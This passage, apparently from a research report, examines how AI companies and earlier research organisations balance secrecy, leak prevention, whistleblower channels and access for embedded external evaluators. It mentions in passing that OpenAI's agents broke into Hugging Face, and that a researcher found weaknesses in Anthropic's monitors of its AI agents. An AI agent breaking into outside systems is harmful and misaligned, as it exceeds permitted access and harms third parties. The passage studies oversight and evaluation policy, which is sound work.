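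*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of more than 100 American employees. Those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. This could be because employers monitor the workplaces with the most trouble, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 200 employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. When everyone had an opportunity to cheat, the monitored group cheated more.

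Thiel and colleagues' explanation is that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their conduct because someone else has taken charge of it. Monitored participants were less likely to cheat when the administrator treated them respectfully and paid them the promised reward. The article does not report how large any of these differences were. Cheating on a short task is also much less serious than giving away an employer's most valuable method, which could end a career.

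The two results are compatible if monitoring deters mainly the behaviour it can detect. In the restaurants, the software looked for a specific kind of theft, and a manager could act on what it found. Survey data in *The impact of awareness of being monitored on computer usage policy compliance* (Raddatz, Marett and Trinkle, 2020) support this reading. Respondents were more willing to follow computer rules when they thought punishment was likely and severe, and the researchers concluded that penalties may work only to the extent that the organisation can detect violations.

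This is a serious limitation for a company that wants to protect ideas. Suppose that without monitoring n people would leak. Monitoring multiplies that number by k, which is below 1 if it deters people and above 1 if it provokes them. It also catches a share d of the leakers in time. Then

leakers who get through = n × k × (1 − d)

If monitoring stops 90% of attempts to leak files, it would have to make those attempts ten times as common to cancel the benefit, but an increase of just over 5% would be enough if it stops only 5% of attempts to leak through conversation. Software that watches computers is therefore easy to justify as a defence against copying. It has almost no direct effect on talking, so even slight resentment of it could make leaks through conversation more common. It could also lead a determined leaker to switch from files to conversation.

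Monitoring software can be worthwhile as a deterrent even if it is bad at identifying individual leakers. If it discourages 30% of potential leakers, their number falls from three to about two before the software flags anyone. This benefit depends on what employees believe about the system, so the company has a reason to tell them that it exists and what it covers.

Records also help investigators after a leak. Google's investigators found Ding's earlier uploads only because a later one prompted them to look, and xAI says it discovered Li's alleged upload in its security logs. Logs that investigators read only for a specific reason produce no false alarms, and they probably feel less intrusive than software that scores everyone every day. They can reveal a theft in time to stop the recipient from using the files, as the order against Li shows, but too late to prevent the copying.

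### Leakers whom support would not reach

Wellbeing support can prevent only those leaks that arise from grievance, stress or carelessness. If grievance caused half of all deliberate leaks and support prevented half of those, deliberate leaks would fall by a quarter. Nobody knows the real proportions, and several important kinds of leaker leak for other reasons.

Someone who leaks on principle may be happy at work. Better benefits, such as parental leave, will not change the mind of an employee who believes that a technique is dangerous, or that no single company or country should control it. A strong sense of mission could make such a person more willing to take risks. Giving the concern a fair hearing is more likely to work, but that falls more under disclosure rules than wellbeing.

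A planted employee is loyal to someone else from the first day. A supportive manager will see a pleasant, productive colleague and may give that person wider access. The relevant defences are background checks, limits on access and counterintelligence work. Support might help indirectly if it makes co-workers comfortable mentioning that something seems odd.

Large job offers are probably the most common difficulty in AI. A researcher who accepts one may like the old employer and intend to keep every promise, but still leaves with years of tacit knowledge. Good working conditions can make people less inclined to leave, and *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* lists better retention among the benefits of organisational support. But good conditions can hardly compete with an offer that would multiply someone's pay. Opportunity also seems to have motivated Ding, who hoped to run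 his own company. No public evidence suggests that he was taking revenge on Google.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

No published study appears to have tested whether support, trust or monitoring affects leaks at an AI company. The closest evidence comes from the high-tech firms that Hannah studied about two decades ago. Martin and Mercer point out that personnel security in general relies on customs and practices "many of which have only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

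The results may not carry over, because the workforces differ. A restaurant worker who steals from the till knows it is theft, but an AI researcher who explains an idea to a friend at another company may regard it as ordinary scientific conversation. Many AI researchers trained in universities, where sharing results earns them credit, and some live or socialise with people who work for rivals. They can also find another job easily, so they may fear dismissal less than a waiter would. But they may care more about their reputation in a small field, which could make social disapproval a stronger deterrent.

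The studies also looked at different behaviour from accidental disclosure. Moore and colleagues asked about theft and sabotage, Posey and Shoss about breaches of security policies, and Thiel and colleagues about cheating, all of which involve breaking a rule that the person knows. Someone who discloses information by accident is not knowingly breaking a rule, so neither a grievance nor the fear of punishment need affect whether it happens. Training people to recognise what is sensitive may do more to prevent accidental disclosure than making them happier.

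An AI company could run a useful experiment on careless disclosure, which is easier to measure than deliberate leaking. If 3,000 staff included three deliberate leakers, a programme that halved the risk for a randomly chosen half of them would leave an average of 0.75 leakers in that half and 1.5 in the other, a difference no one could tell from chance. To measure careless disclosure, the company could hire people to strike up conversations with its researchers at conferences, with the staff's general consent, and record how often they obtain a harmless detail that the company has marked as secret. It could then compare teams that had received training, a lighter workload or quicker answers to access requests with teams that had not. It could also count how many researchers reported the conversation afterwards, which would directly test whether trust brings early warnings.

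## How research organisations have set rules on secrecy and openness

Several research organisations have written down their rules on secrecy and openness, and a few have left records of how the rules worked. These records usually show a rule's purpose and drawbacks, but they contain much less about whether leaks fell, because an organisation cannot count leaks it never discovered.

### Free discussion at Los Alamos

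General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that compartmentalisation was "the very heart of security". He wanted to limit what any one spy could learn and to keep scientists working on their assigned tasks instead of following their curiosity.

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bombs, was a partial exception. Its director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff discussed problems from across the laboratory. Groves thought the meetings were a security risk but let them continue. The army had put the laboratory on a remote mesa, censored its mail and restricted travel, so the scientists could talk fairly freely inside it. David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's official history, thought the colloquium mattered more for the sense of common effort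 it gave people than for the information it spread.

Stricter rules elsewhere in the project had drawbacks. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told a congressional committee in 1945 that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier. He said scientists had failed to put two and two together "because the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard had long opposed Groves, and nobody can check his estimate.

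Richard Feynman gave a more specific example in a 1975 talk about his time at Los Alamos. A group of young soldiers there ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they worked nights, invented better procedures and solved nine problems in three months, nine times their earlier rate. Feynman had also just taken over the group, so better management may explain part of the improvement.

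Secrecy could also be dangerous. According to Feynman, workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stored material in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction because the army had not told them what they were making. They could not follow the safety rules intelligently until someone explained the physics.

At least four people at Los Alamos passed information to the Soviet Union. The most damaging was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team in 1944. In June 1945 he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, had offered the Soviets information about the same design when he was 19. Both acted out of political conviction. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb.

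Closing the colloquium would probably not have stopped either man. Both worked on implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the plutonium bomb's metal core. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, called Fuchs one of its most valuable members. Any rule that let Fuchs do his job would have let him learn most of what he gave away. He may have learned more about other groups' work from the colloquium, but better vetting would have been a more direct defence. Fuchs had been a communist in Germany, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him.

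David Greenglass, an army machinist who also spied, could supply only rough sketches of the parts he helped to make. That fits Groves's theory that restricting what each person can see limits what they can leak, but the sketches may also have been rough because Greenglass understood much less physics than a scientist would.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage had saved it one to two years. Soviet scientists had more than one source, so they could compare reports and worry less about deliberate deception. The Los Alamos rules failed to keep the design from the Soviet Union, but they may still have been the right choice for a laboratory trying to finish a weapon during a war, since Groves could not know how much longer the work would have taken under stricter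 rules.

### Closed projects at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a practice called tenting, under which only approved staff could know about or discuss a sensitive project. During the development of the reasoning model o1, employees in shared offices had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before talking about it. One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". According to the report, OpenAI sped up its wider security programme after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

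Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that Anthropic limited knowledge of each "compute multiplier", its name for a method that makes training more efficient, to the people who needed it. Only a very small number of people could therefore leak all of these methods, though more could leak one. He declined to give more detail because it might help an adversary.

A tent around a whole project lets its members talk freely, as the fence did at Los Alamos, but a member who leaves may take the entire method with them. Dividing knowledge by method reduces how much one person can take, as RAND's higher levels also would, but makes it harder for staff to notice that two methods would work well together.

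Neither company has published figures on leaks before and after. Reuters reported on OpenAI's Q* project in November 2023, before the Financial Times described tenting. The Information published its article about a "secret technique" behind Astra long afterwards, in September 2026. One article from each period is too few to show a trend. Tenting also could not have prevented the most useful disclosure about o1, because OpenAI itself revealed it when announcing the model.

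### Institutes that publish only by exception

Most universities assume that researchers will publish unless there is a reason not to. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studied how to keep advanced AI under control, reversed this assumption for most of its new research. Nate Soares, its executive director, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

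MIRI had two main reasons for the policy. It feared that a better understanding of AI would also help people build more powerful systems, so a safety result could do harm if it spread. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without first working out whether they should publish them.

Donors and possible recruits could no longer judge most of the institute's new work by reading it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left in 2017, wrote in 2021 that secrecy had already affected relations between colleagues while she worked there. By her account, staff were told not to ask one another about their research, because some would then have had to reveal that they were working on something secret.

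In its December 2020 strategy update, MIRI reported that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. It would be unfair to blame the secrecy without more evidence, but outsiders could not point out mistakes in the unpublished work, and they still cannot learn much from the failure. No important leak from MIRI is publicly known. This is weak evidence that the policy worked, because the institute was small and outsiders do not know whether the unpublished results were worth stealing.

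Conjecture, an AI company in London, published a policy on hazardous information in July 2022. The policy divided information into three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for named groups; and public. The company worried about both speeding up the development of dangerous AI and losing a commercial advantage. Because the policy was published, other organisations could copy it, and collaborators could learn what to expect before they heard anything sensitive.

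Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, treats every new project as secret at first. Anyone who wants a lower level of secrecy has to make the case for it, and the director normally decides. The organisation also promises to actively try to publish whatever it considers safe. This promise matters because projects stay secret unless someone decides otherwise, so a harmless result could stay secret for years if a busy director never got round to considering it.

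None of the three policies came with a published count of leaks, so their effect on leakage is unknown.

### Google DeepMind's delays

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic faced a six-month embargo, and researchers had to persuade several staff members before releasing one. A current researcher told the newspaper that he could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers for general use today.

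The embargo's reported purpose was to stop competitors from benefiting. An embargo can do this without keeping a method secret forever because, as with garden leave, much of the method's advantage may be gone after six months. The researchers can still receive credit when they publish. But if a rival publishes the same idea first, the researchers lose that credit and the embargo no longer protects the idea.

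Some staff reportedly left over the publication rules. A former researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer". A publication rule can therefore cause the kind of leak it is meant to prevent, because a researcher who leaves for a more open laboratory takes tacit knowledge with them. The reports do not show how many people left for this reason or what their new employers learned.

The newspaper's sources also said the company had held back research that made its Gemini models look bad beside a competitor's. A paper comparing the safety of two models gives a rival little technical help, but it may embarrass the company. If managers can use the same review to protect both a training method and the company's reputation, staff may stop believing that research is kept confidential for competitive reasons. Google DeepMind denied blocking papers about security weaknesses in other companies'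 models.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

These company policies are recent, and nobody has compared them with a control group. The economist Daniel Gross made comparisons for an earlier kind of secrecy in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 patent applications secret, roughly 3% of those it received. An order halted the application and barred the inventor from describing the invention to others or applying for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

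The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Gross compared fields and firms that received many orders with those that received few, before and after the orders. He also compared the later influence of secret inventions with that of similar inventions that received no order. The end of the war helped his analysis because most of the orders were lifted at around the same time, for reasons that had little to do with any one invention.

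The secrecy seems to have worked in a narrow sense, since Gross found that it kept sensitive technology out of public view. But it also had drawbacks, as firms and inventors moved away from the fields that received the most orders, fewer of the secret inventions became commercial products, and other people built on them less.

Officials chose the most militarily useful inventions, which may have differed from the others in ways that were not recorded. Wartime demand also rose and fell more sharply in these fields than elsewhere. The comparison between fields reduces these problems but cannot remove them.

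Keeping an invention out of print is also easier than keeping it from spies. The proximity fuse, which makes a shell explode near its target, was among the best-guarded American inventions of the war, yet the engineer Julius Rosenberg gave the Soviet Union a complete one in 1944. Gross's study is good evidence that compulsory secrecy can slow follow-on research, but it does not measure how well secrecy protects against insiders.

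An AI company chooses its own secrets and can use them at once, whereas many of the wartime inventors could neither sell nor discuss their inventions. But a company's secrecy would cause a similar loss of follow-on work by outsiders. Other laboratories used Hoffmann and colleagues' finding about model size and training text to improve their models as soon as it appeared, and outside researchers later corrected some of its details, neither of which could have happened if the finding had been kept secret.

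### Short lists and long lists

If secrecy has drawbacks, an organisation has a reason to use it sparingly. Advocates of keeping few secrets add that this also makes secrecy more effective. Staff can remember a short list of forbidden subjects, and they take a secrecy label more seriously when they rarely see it. Managers can also vet people properly and decide quickly who gets access. Justice Potter Stewart made this argument when he wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified" in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the US Supreme Court allowed newspapers to publish a secret history of the Vietnam War.

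A panel of the US Defense Science Board, led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, had reached a similar view in 1970. It thought the government could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. It warned that secrets were unlikely to last five years and might last only one, because others would discover them independently or obtain them covertly.

The obvious objection is that an organisation which publishes its minor secrets loses all of them for certain. Let V be the total value of the important secrets and v the total value of the minor ones. If the organisation guards everything, each secret has a chance p of leaking. If it guards only the important ones, their chance falls to q, and the minor ones become public. The short list loses less when

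(p − q) × V > (1 − p) × v

If p is 10% and q is 4%, the important secrets must be worth more than 15 times as much as all the minor ones combined. That is quite possible for AI methods, because a few large ideas seem to account for most of the progress, but it is a demanding condition.

The organisation can take minor secrets off the list without publishing them. If it stops guarding them and 40% leak, the important secrets need to be worth only five times as much as the minor ones to justify the short list. However, publishing brings benefits that the formula leaves out, such as recruits, corrections from outsiders and credit for staff. Nobody has measured p or q, so the calculation shows only what someone would have to believe to prefer the short list.

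A company that publishes nine of the ten parts of its method draws attention to the tenth. It may also misjudge which part to withhold, since early tests can mislead. A delay like Google DeepMind's can help with both problems, because it gives the company time to test an idea before deciding whether to publish it.

A list also has to cover information that does not look like a technique. In its staff rules, METR (2026), the non-profit evaluator, warns that confirming a lack of access to something "reveals information by exclusion". It also warns about sensitive names in calendar entries and about betting on public prediction markets with inside knowledge. Although METR has six levels of confidentiality, employees don't have to remember which rule applies, because the names of documents and chat channels start with the level.

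### OpenAI's exit agreements

Rules on confidentiality can also cover criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for the news site Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign even though the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

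OpenAI's agreements banning criticism of the company were meant to protect its reputation. They added little protection for algorithmic insights, because employees were separately bound to keep confidential information secret. The agreements also leaked, and the resulting reports harmed OpenAI more than most of the criticism it had tried to prevent.

Altman said he was embarrassed by the equity terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company then released most former employees from the ban on criticism. Altman later said, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI had removed the clauses in May so that staff would feel comfortable raising concerns.

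In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, seven of whom gave their names, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to report dangers to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They wrote that staff should be free to go to the public until such a process existed, and should use it first once it did. They also accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

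### California's protected channels

California wrote part of this exchange into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

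These employees may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and tell their officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

The protection leaves out many people who might notice something wrong, including engineers who do not work on these risks. It also does not cover conversations with journalists. Other California laws protect employees who report suspected breaches of the law, but many worrying decisions at an AI company are legal.

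Such channels could plausibly reduce leaks to the press. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, about four-fifths of the insiders who received its whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns inside the company or believed their supervisors already knew. Many went to the authorities only after the company had failed to act. But the figure covers only successful reports to a financial regulator, so it is weak evidence about people who call a journalist.

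Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million internal reports at more than a thousand American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies whose staff used their internal reporting system one standard deviation more faced about 7% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements. Greater use may not have caused the difference, because well-run companies may have both more trusting staff and fewer lawsuits. The study also did not measure press leaks or stolen or revealed secrets.

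The record at AI companies does not settle whether internal channels for raising safety concerns reduce leaks. News reports based on unnamed employees continued after SB 53 took effect. There might have been more of them without the law, and public interest in AI safety also rose during the year, which gave journalists more reason to look for sources. A useful test would compare similar companies before and after they opened a channel. It would count only reports about danger, because a safety channel gives employees no reason to stop leaking product news.

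A reporting channel is more likely to prevent leaks if the people who use it get answers. Someone who reports a danger and hears nothing for six months may conclude that the lawful route has failed. The monthly updates that SB 53 requires therefore matter for security as well as for fairness to staff.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can also share information about danger with outside evaluators without making it public. OpenAI has given independent testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, but testers have usually had little time and seen only the models' answers. For example, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

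In autumn 2026 two companies went further. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, like information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can look at that material and publish their conclusions.

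Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms on which Anthropic gives six independent researchers from METR employee-level access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified.

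OpenAI followed in November with four pilots, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman had promised evaluators employee-like access. The pilots' terms are narrower, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Evaluator and company | Team and time | Main access | What the company can keep out of the public report |
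|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Company laptops, office, internal tools, open conversation with staff | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models and training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

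OpenAI's other two partners are METR, which will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models and will give its findings mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential condition of its pilot at OpenAI. The pilot's tightest controls apply to conversations with staff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

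In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that these limits would weaken the assessments. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal chat. Employees "help you find your blind spots," she said. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

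The restrictions make sense as a defence against leaks. An internal chat may contain details from dozens of projects, and the intruder who got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 reached that kind of material. But the restrictions also discourage staff from approaching evaluators, since an employee with a complaint about a manager may not want the company to hear of it first. Anthropic's terms discourage staff less but expose more information.

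### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

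The conflict between openness and secrecy is hard to avoid when the subject is the speed of AI research. The best evidence that a company has found a faster way to improve its models is a description of what it found, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. For other risks, such as a model that deceives its users, the evidence overlaps less with what competitors want to know.

Readers of the report have to trust METR's interpretation, and the evaluators thought that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings. A second independent group with the same access could check that interpretation without making anything public. Transluce's agreement provides another partial safeguard. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, although the Foundation controls OpenAI.

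### What evaluators may carry between companies

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could accidentally pass tacit knowledge from one to another. They cite no case of this happening at an AI company.

An evaluator could leak information without revealing a document. After seeing a monitoring method fail at one company, an evaluator may ask unusually sharp questions about it at the next. A question such as "Have you tried checking this earlier in training?" could be ordinary professional advice or a hint from a competitor's confidential work, and the evaluator may not know which.

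Charnock and colleagues recommend several safeguards from other industries, including confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on the company's premises, and access only to the information an evaluator's role requires. Companies can also let evaluators run tests through a controlled interface without handing over the model. These measures work well to stop files from leaving the company but do much less to stop evaluators from sharing what they remember.

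METR tries to limit who learns confidential information. Only researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see its answers. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and call its developer the "playful-panda lab". New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also logs and reviews every slip and near miss. If it published the yearly totals, they would be among the field's few direct measurements of accidental disclosure.

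Assigning separate teams to Anthropic and OpenAI would reduce the risk further, but METR's judgement is useful partly because it can compare companies. A waiting period before an evaluator joins an AI company would also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes such periods for moves in both directions, and OpenAI's protocols for its pilots also cover them. A waiting period would not reduce the risk from an evaluator who moves from one assessment to the next without changing employer.

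Six evaluators with separate duties and close supervision add little to the risk of leaks, because engineers already move between these companies with far more detailed knowledge than an evaluator gets in six weeks. The evaluators are a more serious concern if their work gives them a view across many compartments that no ordinary employee has.

### Secrecy and public oversight

Critics of greater secrecy argue that outsiders cannot judge dangers that are hidden from them, particularly when a company uses its strongest models internally for months before releasing them. These critics also say that safety researchers elsewhere cannot test, correct or use methods that a company keeps to itself.

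Outside scrutiny can find real problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Openness to an outsider probably improved security in this case, because weak monitoring can let secrets escape.

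Charnock and colleagues want developers to report what their internal models can do, how they use them, what safeguards they have and who oversees them. For instance, a company would state how long its models work without human direction, and what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews. Neither answer would reveal the company's techniques, but the researchers accept that some other answers could help competitors. Reporting a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research, for example, might reveal that a new training run had begun and might push rivals to speed up.

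One proposal is to publish summaries, delay sensitive details and give the rest to regulators or evaluators under confidentiality agreements. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that publishing more could not by itself create justified trust, because much of the material needs expert interpretation. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and possible buyers under similar confidentiality terms.

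Confidential reports allow oversight without publication, because a regulator who reads one can demand a change. They help safety research less, because a university researcher who never sees the report cannot build on the method. Anthropic addresses this problem by publishing its interpretability work while keeping its training methods secret, provided that the two can be separated. MIRI doubted that they always could be. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, and it later helped to turn language models into successful commercial products.

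Some people also doubt that better security at AI companies is desirable at all, because they think each improvement makes racing to develop new models slightly more attractive. They argue that a company would gain little by paying to develop a model first if rivals could steal it immediately, but that the winner might keep a decisive advantage if theft were impossible.

The prediction does not fit investors' behaviour very well. OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025, when few experts thought any AI company could keep out a determined state. Investors may have expected to profit before anyone copied the models, or may have cared more about computing power and customers than about secret methods. The argument is also no reason to let criminals obtain dangerous techniques.

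Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness*. He thought that a leading company or country that kept its secrets would have time to slow down and solve safety problems, whereas one with a rival a few months behind would not. This helps only if the leader uses the time for safety. Secrecy can also make that harder to check, since outsiders would need to know how large the lead was and how the leader was using it. Evaluators with access to this information could report on it without publishing the leader's methods, though METR's redacted assessment shows how much of their evidence the public might have to take on trust.
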